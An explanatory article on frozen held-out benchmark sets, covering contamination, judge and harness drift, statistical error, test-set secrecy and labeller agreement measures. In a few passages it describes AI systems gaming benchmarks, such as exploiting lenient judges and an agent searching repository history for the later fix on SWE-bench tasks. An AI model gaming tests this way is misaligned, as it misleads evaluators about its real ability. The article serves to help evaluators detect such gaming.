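# Frozen held-out evaluation sets and the detection of benchmark gaming over time

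## What a frozen held-out set is, and why scores on it change

A held-out set is a collection of test items that developers keep out of an AI system's training and use only to measure it. The set is frozen when its maintainers fix the items, labels and scoring rules at a stated date and version. Freezing is meant to make scores comparable over time, so that a gap between the scores of last year's system and this year's reflects a difference between the systems, although it often does so only in part and sometimes not at all.

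For example, a developer may have several thousand factual questions with known answers. Most go into a training set, from which the model learns, and some go into a validation set, which the developer uses to compare versions and settings. The last 500 form the test set, which the developer doesn't use until the model is finished. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, reserves the test set for a procedure that the developer has already chosen and frozen. It counts any data consulted in deciding when to stop training as development data, whatever they are called.

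Each of the 500 items contains a question and whatever a grader needs to score an answer. For the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?", the grader needs the reference label, 1869. A few lines of code can check a bare "1869" but are less reliable on a paragraph that mentions three dates. Evaluators therefore often use an automated judge, a language model that reads the question, the label and the answer and returns a verdict. SimpleQA, a public test of short factual questions, is graded this way, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that the choice of judge in such tests can have a sizeable effect on the score. Where a task has no single right answer, as with summaries, the reference label is a human verdict on a particular output. People disagree about such verdicts, and researchers measure how much they disagree with agreement coefficients.

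Suppose model A got 400 items right on the test in January, or 80%. Its successor, model B, got 415 right in September, or 83%.

The practice of testing a model on held-out data goes back to the late 1950s. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe, who had asked for the data, trained his recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, in what may have been the first such split. By 1973 Duda and Hart were warning against "training on the testing data", meaning repeatedly refining a classifier in response to its results on one test. Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet, and for decades this worked better than it should have. *The emerging science of machine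 learning benchmarks* points out that model rankings largely carried over from one image dataset to another, although absolute scores did not. The same essay explains that this record is a poor guide today because language models train on huge crawls of the web, so evaluators no longer know what a model has seen. Calling a published set "held-out" now means assuming that it was not in the model's training data. This is one reason why ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, reports record scores only on unpublished sets, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes.

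### What can be frozen

An evaluator can freeze five parts of an evaluation separately: the items, the labels, the stored outputs of past systems, the judge and the harness. Many comparisons over time keep one or two of these fixed while the rest change.

Benchmark items change more often than outsiders expect. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, has repaired tasks and new time and memory limits, and it drops the saturated tasks. These changes are good maintenance, but they mean that scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 come from different tests.

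Freezing a test set's labels preserves any mistakes in them. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert discusses a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Lambert objects that oganesson is probably a solid, probably reactive, and exists only where physicists have made a few atoms of it. If the label stays frozen, every careful model loses the same mark, which does little harm to comparisons between them. Correcting the label partway through a series of tests does more harm, because scores then change even though the models have not.

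If the evaluator kept model A's 500 answers from January, the judge in use in September can grade them again. Because the answers have not changed, A should still get 80% if the judge's verdicts are stable.

The judge may change, because most judges are commercial models accessed over the internet, and the company that runs one can replace it without telling anybody. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a way to monitor for this using an anchor set, a group of fixed outputs with fixed human labels that the current judge rescores at intervals. Changes in the product under test cannot affect these outputs, so a widening gap between the judge's labels and the human ones suggests that the judge has changed. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as judge, scores shifted by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 in two different domains. Those were graded marks on rubrics, so the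 figure does not transfer directly to a test of right and wrong answers. Still, a shift of that size would be enough to account for the whole difference between A and B. Judge drift is a change in how a judge scores the same outputs, while score drift is any change over time in the scores on a set, whatever the cause.

The harness is the prompts, tools, settings and scoring code used to test a model. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four software packages for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each package used a different prompt, and default temperatures (the setting for randomness in a model's answers) ranged from 0 to 1. These differences had little effect on scores on this simple test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, switching the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and runs it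 as an agent) changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a larger effect, for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for a newer model at maximum effort: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserves reasoning between requests. The second harness reached 99.9% at a lower effort setting, and press reports compared that figure with GPT-5.6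 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

Hardware also affects scores. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with the same model, harness and tasks, varying only the memory and processing power. Scores were 6 points higher with the most generous limits than with the strictest. This was partly because fewer runs crashed, but with generous limits agents also solved tasks using methods that had run out of memory under stricter limits.

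One argument against permanently freezing the harness is that developers train their models inside particular harnesses, and Lambert holds that testing them in another one understates what they can do. OpenAI accordingly recommends the settings that its customers use. ARC Prize keeps a plain common harness so that models are compared under the same conditions. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first measures what a model can do at its best, while the second measures how much better it is than the last one. The common harness is the safer choice for tracking scores over time, and an evaluator who also wants the best case can report it separately, as ARC Prize now does.

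### Seven causes of a higher score

Model B scored 83% where model A scored 80%. Any of the following could be why, alone or together.

- Greater ability: B answers more questions of this kind correctly, including questions that nobody has written yet.
- Contamination: B's training data contained some of the items, their answers or close copies, so B recalls answers that it could not otherwise have given.
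- Adaptive overfitting: B's developers tried many versions against these 500 items and kept the top scorer, so part of the gain is a lucky fit to this particular set.
- Gaming: B exploits a weakness of the test or the grader, for instance with vague answers that the judge marks as correct, and knows no more than A did.
- A more lenient grader: the judge, or the human standard behind the labels, now accepts answers that it rejected in January.
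- A changed harness: B had a better prompt, a search tool or more time, and A would have gained from them too.
- Chance: B had a good run, or the 500 items happen to suit it, and on another run or another 500 the gain would shrink or vanish.

A lenient grader, a changed harness or chance can raise a model's score even when the model hasn't changed, though most readers take a higher score to mean greater ability. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that later models in a family may look better partly because of cleaner benchmarks, better prompting, stronger tools and updated graders. These causes can also offset each other. A three-point gain might consist of one point from ability and four from contamination, minus two from a bad run.

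Contamination can be large enough to decide a ranking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) on 20 benchmarks and looked for test items that the models wrote out in full, with answers, even though the items were not in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for these items, the average of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and the model went from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost 1.5 points. The detected leaks contributed at most 16.6 points to ERNIE's average. They may have contributed less, since the model might have solved some of the leaked items without having memorized them. Any undetected leaks would add to this maximum.

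The same paper distinguishes this "benchleaking" from "benchmaxxing", in which developers target a benchmark without its test items entering the training data. They write similar questions, tune the model to the answer format or guess what the grader rewards. Guessing what the grader rewards is close to gaming, but practice on similar questions may teach the model skills that are useful beyond the test, or only patterns specific to that test.

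How models game a benchmark depends on how it is graded. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* described how a model trained on GPT-4's writing can score higher with a GPT-4 judge while human testers like it less, because it has learned GPT-4's style but not its accuracy. When a benchmark grades code by running tests, an agent can search for the existing solution. Lambert cites an open model that, in 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench tasks, searched the project's history for the later change that had fixed the bug.

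### How large a rise chance can produce

Of the seven causes, chance is the easiest to put a number on. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the one that an unlimited supply of similar items would give, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For model A, p is 0.8 and n is 500, so the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.0179, or about 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, in each direction, so A's score of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%, a range that includes B's score of 83%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n.

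*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the formula. The formula treats the 500 questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and it accounts for chance both in which questions were drawn and in how the model happened to answer them. Two models tested on the same frozen set face the same questions, so Miller recommends taking the difference on each item rather than comparing two separate scores. When the scores are treated as separate, the 3-point difference between A and B has a margin of 4.8 points either way, which is too wide to show which model is better. If B got 20 items right that A missed, and missed 5 that A got right, the gain is still 3 points, but the item-by-item margin is 1.9 and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If B had instead gained 40 items and lost 25, the margin would be 3.1 and the result would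 be inconclusive. Telling these cases apart requires item-by-item results, because the overall percentages can be the same in both.

The formula understates the standard error when items come in groups. Ten questions about one passage are not independent evidence, and on DROP, a reading test built this way, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. This problem appears to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The usual confidence interval also becomes unreliable on small sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred items and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 400 right out of 500, the Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, nearly the same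 as the usual one.

Agents that work through long tasks vary more from run to run than models that answer questions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Many announced improvements are smaller than that. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of any lead below 3 points on such tests until the setups are known to match, and notes that differences in computing resources add variation on top of the statistical error.

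Passing all these checks shows only that chance does not explain a gain. ERNIE's lead would have passed them easily. An evaluator who has also frozen the judge and the harness can rule out a lenient grader and a changed setup, but greater ability, contamination, adaptive overfitting and gaming could each still raise the score on the same 500 items. The problem grows with every month the set stays in use, because its items have another chance to leak and developers have another chance to tune against it. Rerunning the frozen test cannot separate these four explanations. The evaluator needs a comparison in which the items, the grader, or what the model can have seen is different, and whose result would depend on whether B had learned more or had only learned the test.

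## Building, splitting and freezing the set

The people who build a test set largely decide which of these comparisons anyone can make later. If they publish every item, testing next year's model on unseen items will require writing new ones. Others can repeat this year's test only if the builders keep a record of the settings.

### From an ability to a pool of items

Builders start by describing the ability they want to measure and the population of tasks that the items should represent. "Medical knowledge" is too vague for this purpose. With a description like "questions that a hospital pharmacist could answer in five minutes without reference books", item writers know what to include, and other writers have a chance of producing a second set of the same kind later. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) separates a benchmark's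 content (questions, answer key, scoring rules) from its design (the ability it is supposed to measure and the evidence that scores reflect that ability). If a test is sold as a measure of general intelligence but consists mostly of coding and factual recall questions, its design is faulty, and careful work on the items won't fix it.

Builders can sample items from existing material, such as exam papers or software projects, or pay people to write new ones. Sampling is cheap, but the material and its answers have often been on the web for years. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) announced private leaderboards with prompts that experts wrote from scratch. Mathematicians wrote the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve.

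The next step is to remove near-duplicates, because a private item is not really held out if the public part contains a close copy. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing items while ignoring capitalization and punctuation. To find reworded copies, a builder can search for long runs of shared words, then use embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) to list the most similar pairs for a person to check. Both searches can miss items made from the same template or source passage, so it is safer to keep each group of such items on one side of the split, as Bledsoe did with each writer's characters.

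A pilot with people and a few models reveals questions that have two right answers, that nobody understands or that everybody gets right. It also shows how often two models disagree, which the builder needs to know to choose the size of the set. Piloting on a commercial model sends the questions to the company that runs it, but builders can avoid this by running open-weight models on their own machines.

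### How many items are enough

Suppose two systems answer the same n items. Count +1 for each item that only B gets right, −1 for each that only A gets right, and 0 for the rest. The average of these numbers is B's lead. If q is the share of items on which exactly one system is right, and δ is the true lead, the standard error of the measured lead is

SE = √((q − δ²)/n)

A lead is significant at the usual 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But a true lead of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because chance pushes the measured lead below the true one as often as above it. To pass four times out of five, the true lead must be a further 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

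n ≈ 7.84 × (q − δ²)/δ²

If the pilot models disagree on 13% of items and the builder wants to detect a lead of 3 points, the set needs 7.84 × (0.13 − 0.0009)/0.0009, or about 1,125 items. If the models disagree on only 5% of items, about 430 are enough. Detecting a lead of 1 point at 13% disagreement takes about 10,200. The smallest lead that the 500-item test in the running example can reliably detect at 13% disagreement is about 4.5 points. Testing the systems on different items would require far more items, about 2,600 per system to detect the same 3-point lead at scores of 80% and 83%.

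Many well-known sets are much smaller than this. The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks. If two models' results differ on 13% of them, the smallest lead that the test can reliably detect is about 9 points. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of them public, so each private problem is worth 2.4 points. Sets this small can show a jump of 20 or 30 points, but they can't rank models that are nearly equal.

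When test items are easy to generate, an evaluator can decide how many to use after seeing the entries. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a forum reply about a contest on the platform AIcrowd, the organisers say they will generate new items from private random seeds for the final ranking and use as many as they need to separate the closest competitors.

### Public, semi-private and private parts

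ARC Prize divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets, an approach that has become a common reference. The public tasks show developers the format and let outsiders run the test themselves. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models through their APIs (the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model) and reserves the private tasks for competitions. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, entrants in that year's contest saw running standings from the semi-private set, but the private set decided the prizes, so nobody could tune an entry to the tasks that counted. Because entries ran on the private set without internet access, these best-protected tasks can't be used to compare GPT, Claude and other models available only through an API, which are the models most readers ask about.

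Builders who want to compare scores between parts of a set should assign items to the parts at random within bands of difficulty. ARC Prize calibrated the evaluation parts of ARC-AGI-2 to within about one percentage point of each other, based on results from people and AI systems. It had not done this for ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier than its semi-private ones. In ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder.

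The calibration matters because ARC Prize uses the gap between public and semi-private scores to look for leaks. Developers are more likely to have overfitted the public tasks, so the foundation treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. The gap also narrows as both scores approach 100%, so it becomes less informative as models solve the test. For outside submissions to ARC-AGI-2, the foundation accepts a new score only if the two results are within 3 points of each other. With 120 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so chance will sometimes disqualify a legitimate entry.

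Once the parts are settled, the builder gives them a version name and a date. Epoch AI called the private problems in the first FrontierMath release "frontiermath-2025-02-28-private", and it keeps a dated changelog. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, helps show that the file is unchanged, because changing even one character produces a different string. Publishing the hash of a private file commits the maintainers to its contents without revealing them, and an auditor who later receives the file can check that it is the same one. Separate hashes for the items, the labels and the scoring code show which of these has changed.

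### Who holds the items

Truong and colleagues compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, the American college entrance test. A student remembers a few questions at most, but when a model is tested through an API, its provider can log the full text of every question. The provider doesn't receive the answer key, which helps a little, but it could pay experts to work out the answers.

ARC Prize requires zero-data-retention agreements from the companies whose models it tests, though outsiders can't check that the companies delete the data. It also switches off web search so that models can't leak tasks through their search queries. It still expects some leakage, so it calls the set semi-private and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

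In June 2026 the arrangement broke down for one leading model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that the company would keep all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days to support its safety work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because of this policy. Anthropic's business customers also disliked the rule, and in September the company let eligible customers use the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

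The usual precaution for published files is a canary string, a long random marker that appears nowhere else. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes one in its files with a request not to train on them. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete every document that contains it. This filter guards against accidental training on the files, but it misses questions copied without the marker, for example into a forum post, and a developer who doesn't care about the problem may not run it.

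The most cautious approach is to use each item once. Scale AI comes close to this. By default, its leaderboards list a model only if no earlier model from the same developer has been run on the prompts, because the developer may have logged them. Scale may make an exception for major launches, which it shows in grey with a warning. The rule protects the prompts well, but it usually rules out comparing a developer's successive models on the same prompts, which is the purpose of a frozen set. Scale planned to refresh the prompts several times a year, and scores from different batches are comparable only if the batches are equally hard.

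OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and also competes on it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI was to receive the holdout problems but not their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who contributed had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal it. Epoch said in the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. None of this is evidence that OpenAI did train on it, but outsiders have better grounds for trusting OpenAI's score on the holdout than its score on the rest. Even the holdout is weaker than a set whose questions OpenAI has never seen.

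| | ARC Prize | Scale AI | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, including AI companies | Scale AI, which also sells training data | OpenAI, for the core problems |
| What developers can see | Public tasks; semi-private tasks during API tests | Prompts during API tests | OpenAI: all the commissioned problems, with solutions except for the holdout |
| Main safeguard | Zero-retention agreements and new versions | First exposure only | Holdout of 50 and a verbal promise |
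| Outside checking | Academic panel; public tasks and results | Published methods; planned external review | 12 public problems with logs |

ARC Prize's arrangement is the best of the three for tracking models over time because its sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks, the same test can be used on successive models from one company, and outsiders can at least rerun the public part.

### Freezing the harness

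Protecting the items achieves little if the evaluator runs them differently each time. Scaffolds can shift scores on agent tasks by more than 10 points, as the previous section described, but Epoch AI found that the largest source of error was the provider, the company whose servers run the model. This matters most for open-weight models, which many companies host. Epoch ran GLM-4.6 on the same GPQA-Diamond science questions through 15 providers. A chart reproduced in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows the model scoring around 80% through the best providers and below 40% through the worst. Some providers refused requests under heavy traffic, and others returned empty answers or cut long ones short. Epoch counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which it doesn't do for the scores it normally publishes, so a careful evaluator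 would see a narrower range.

Prompts and temperatures mattered much less on the same test. Scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across configurations, but Epoch says the differences were not statistically significant and that scores varied about as much when it repeated the test without changing anything. The Decoder reported the spread as an effect of the configuration.

An evaluator with a private set may have to choose between the provider that gives more accurate results and the one that better protects the test items. The developer's own API is the natural reference for how well a model should perform, but Epoch notes that it often comes with weaker data guarantees than a third party offers.

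The scoring rules must also cover questions the model doesn't answer. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some questions to Claude Fable 5, and an evaluator could either count these as failures or pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, did both. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 93.18% and ranked second with the fallback, and scored 55.56% and ranked 94th without it. Both figures are valid, but an evaluator who switched rules between models would record a change of about 38 points that came from the rule alone.

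A usable record of the harness is therefore long and detailed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt and the exact version of each mathematics library that the model may use. It also gives the limit of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and says that the model is forced to answer after 660,000. The record should also list the items that ran. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, it could run only 477 of the 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems.

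Harnesses eventually have to change, because providers retire old interfaces and new models need new settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would let providers use different settings if these are general-purpose, open to all customers and reported along with their cost. That is fair to the providers, but it doesn't show how new scores compare with old ones. For that, the evaluator has to run at least one older model under both the old harness and the new.

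### Secrecy and openness

Part of the case for hiding test items comes from economics. Truong and colleagues review models in which an evaluator sets a test and a developer decides what to work on. In one, by Braverman and Garg, the best achievable result requires some randomness in the scores, which a hidden and changing test set would supply. In another, by Ederer and colleagues, an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the parts of a test, and developers respond by working on all the parts. But revealing more about the test can be the better policy if developers would use the information to improve the ability itself and not just the score.

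The case for open test sets is that outsiders can't rerun a private test, study where models fail on it, or judge whether its questions measure what the leaderboard's name claims. They also have to trust the evaluator's motives. Truong and colleagues, drawing on Bansal and Maini's *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), object that Scale AI sells training data to the kind of company it ranks. Its customers' models might do well because their training data resembles the test, even if nobody intended it.

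Secrecy also allows mistakes to survive. In June 2026, more than a year after the first release, Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the set. Only 12 problems had been public, so outsiders had little chance to find the errors. Errors can survive in public sets too, as the oganesson answer in Humanity's Last Exam suggests, but outsiders can at least report them. Corrections on this scale also make old scores hard to compare with new ones. In its combined index of AI capabilities, Epoch rescales the old results so that the highest score possible despite the errors counts as 100%. With an error rate of 40%, an old score of 30% becomes 50%. This is a reasonable adjustment, but retesting the older models on the corrected set is better, and Epoch prefers those results where it has them.

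Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the content private and making the design public, as the SAT does. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly suggests that evaluators can share test-run records for a representative subset of tasks and keep the remaining tasks as a held-out set. This seems the most sensible compromise, but a public design tells developers what the hidden items look like, a drawback usually left out of the argument. Claude Opus 5 made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games by another author, Opus 5 was statistically level with two rivals. This is weak evidence, since the two tests may measure different things, but keeping individual tasks secret cannot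 prevent practice on the format.

### Whether private sets stay useful for longer

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for evidence on this in 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest that anyone has observed. Their index takes the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divides the gap between them by its standard error:

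R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The standard error has the usual form, but with √n in place of n, the number of items, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. On a 500-item test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%, using √n gives a standard error of 9.7 points and an S of 0.84, which counts as high saturation, while using n gives 2.1 points and 0.02, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues found that the two versions ranked the benchmarks in much the same order but put only 18% of them in the same category. Their main finding, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, therefore depends heavily on the formula, while comparisons between types of benchmark depend on it less.

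In those comparisons, older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so. The size result partly follows from how S is calculated, since a larger n shrinks the standard error and lowers S even when the scores stay the same. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, so Akhtar and colleagues conclude that builders should not rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence.

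That advice may well be right, but the data provide little evidence either way, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of public benchmarks saturate and only a quarter of private ones do, a sample of four private benchmarks would contain on average one saturated benchmark instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Saturation also differs from gaming. If five models learn to solve every problem in a secret set, S reaches 1 without any gaming. If one developer's model has memorised half of a public set and the other models have seen none of it, the scores may spread out and S may fall. A much larger study of this kind could therefore still find that private sets saturate as fast as public ones, even if the private scores were far more trustworthy.

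## Human labels and how agreement between labellers is measured

Keeping test items secret protects them from leaks but doesn't improve their labels. The builder needs to know how often another competent person would give the same label, and whether that label is right. This applies both to entries in an answer key and to judgments of particular outputs. Agreement coefficients measure only consistency, but papers often quote them as if they measured correctness too. Auditors have found many wrong answers in several well-known test sets.

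### How people produce a label

Labelling starts with written guidelines that define each label and settle likely borderline cases. For the 500 factual questions in the running example, the guidelines would specify how to grade "around 1870", or an answer that gives the right year and then contradicts it. The graders practise on a few dozen outputs that won't appear in the test, then discuss their verdicts. If they interpreted the guidelines differently, the builder revises the wording before the actual labelling begins.

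Two or more people label each item without seeing each other's verdicts. They also shouldn't know which system wrote an output, because a labeller who knows an output came from the newest model may expect it to be better. For the same reason, an evaluator comparing systems from different years can shuffle old and new outputs together.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a careful version of this procedure. Each pair in its dataset shows a case before and after an edit to a piece of evidence, and written rules decide the verdicts. Three reviewers independently checked 400 pairs drawn at random from 6,913. They couldn't see the reference verdict on the edited case, the models' judgments or each other's answers. They learned the purpose of each edit only after judging its effect, since people tend to find what they have been told to expect. Afterwards they settled their disagreements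 by checking the text and wrote down their reasons. They kept cases where "unknown" was the right answer separate from cases where they couldn't determine the right answer.

This last step, adjudication, can be a majority vote, a discussion or a ruling by a senior expert. Voting takes little effort but doesn't take the labellers' reasons into account. In several reviews reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a vote would have gone against the one expert who knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that was essential to confirming an answer.

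Builders should store every vote along with the final label, the labeller's identity (or a code for it) and the version of the guidelines. Votes of 5–0 and 3–2 produce the same final label, but only the unanimous label is secure. Others also need the votes to check whether a different adjudication rule would change the results. For example, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, used five labellers and took the lowest score whenever the vote was tied, which is a defensible rule.

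### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it takes no account of how often the two would have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random but in the same proportions. Multiplying the two people's shares for each label and adding up the products gives pₑ. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below it.

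Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect. In each of the three sets below, they agree on 90 answers. Of the other 10, the first grader accepts five and the second accepts the other five.

| Set | Both "correct" | Both "incorrect" | Split | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Skewed | 85 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
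| Very skewed | 90 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the balanced set, each grader accepts half of the answers, so pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. In the skewed set, each accepts 90 of the 100, which raises pₑ to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The graders' agreement exceeds chance by 0.08 out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. In the very skewed set, pₑ is 0.905, slightly above the observed agreement, so kappa is slightly negative.

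The low values reflect real disagreement about which answers are faulty. In the very skewed set, each grader marked five answers as faulty, but they had none in common. If the purpose of the grading is to find faulty answers, these labels are useless, despite the 90% agreement. Someone who marked all 100 answers correct without reading them would agree with either grader 95% of the time, more often than the graders agree with each other.

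*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely percent agreement and kappa can differ. Its labellers were language models, but kappa is calculated the same way for people. The models marked whether a medical chatbot's reply advised laboratory tests or a specialist, which few replies did. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.58% of replies with a kappa of 0.000, while OLMo and Qwen agreed on 96.24% with a kappa of 0.375. On a different label, whether the reply suggested managing the symptoms at home, Llama and OLMo agreed on only 31.08% of replies, and kappa was again 0.000. Kappa is zero whenever one labeller gives every item the same label, whether the other labeller uses that label often or rarely, so neither kappa nor percent agreement is sufficient on its own.

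Kappa depends on the mix of items, so it can change between runs of a repeated test even when the graders' accuracy does not. Suppose two graders each misjudge 5.3% of answers at random, so that they agree on about 90%. Their kappa is 0.80 when half of the answers are truly correct, 0.59 when 90% are, and 0.43 when 95% are. As models improve, kappa therefore falls even if the graders are just as careful as before, and an evaluator could mistake this for a decline in labelling quality. Publishing all four counts in the table, or at least the agreement on each label separately, helps readers interpret the change. Agreement on "incorrect" is twice the number of answers that both graders marked incorrect, divided by the total number of "incorrect" verdicts from both graders. In the three cases above, it is 90%, 65% and 49%.

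### What counts as good agreement

The words often used to describe kappa values come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch. On their scale, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". They called the divisions arbitrary. The three example sets would count as "substantial", "moderate" and "poor", although the graders agreed equally often in all of them. Thresholds for acceptable labels also vary. Liu and colleagues use 0.60 and note that many texts require 0.80.

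Small samples make these verbal categories even less reliable. With 100 answers, the 95% interval around the skewed set's kappa of 0.44 runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, which covers everything from "slight" to "substantial". A builder can set a more useful threshold by considering what the labels are for, since labels good enough to show a 20-point difference between two systems may be far too noisy to show a 2-point one.

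### Other coefficients for other data

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, which makes little sense on a rating scale. Weighted kappa charges more for larger disagreements:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ)/(Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ)

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first person put in category i and the second in category j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty, which is zero when i = j. On a three-point scale, linear weights penalise confusing "poor" with "good" twice as much as confusing "poor" with "fair", and quadratic weights penalise it four times as much. The choice of weights changes the result, so a paper should name them.

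Weighted kappa also requires the categories to form a real scale. In the drug-discovery study, labellers judged whether an AI agent's work was below, on or above its intended scope. Granqvist and colleagues point out that weighted kappa doesn't strictly suit this dimension, because "below" and "above" are opposite failures and neither is better than the other.

For more than two labellers, Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula as Cohen's but calculates observed and chance agreement differently. Observed agreement on an item is the share of pairs of labellers who agree on it. Five people form ten pairs, so a 4–1 split counts as 0.6 and a 3–2 split as 0.4. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the votes. Every item needs the same number of votes, but different people may label different items. The standard version ignores any order among the labels.

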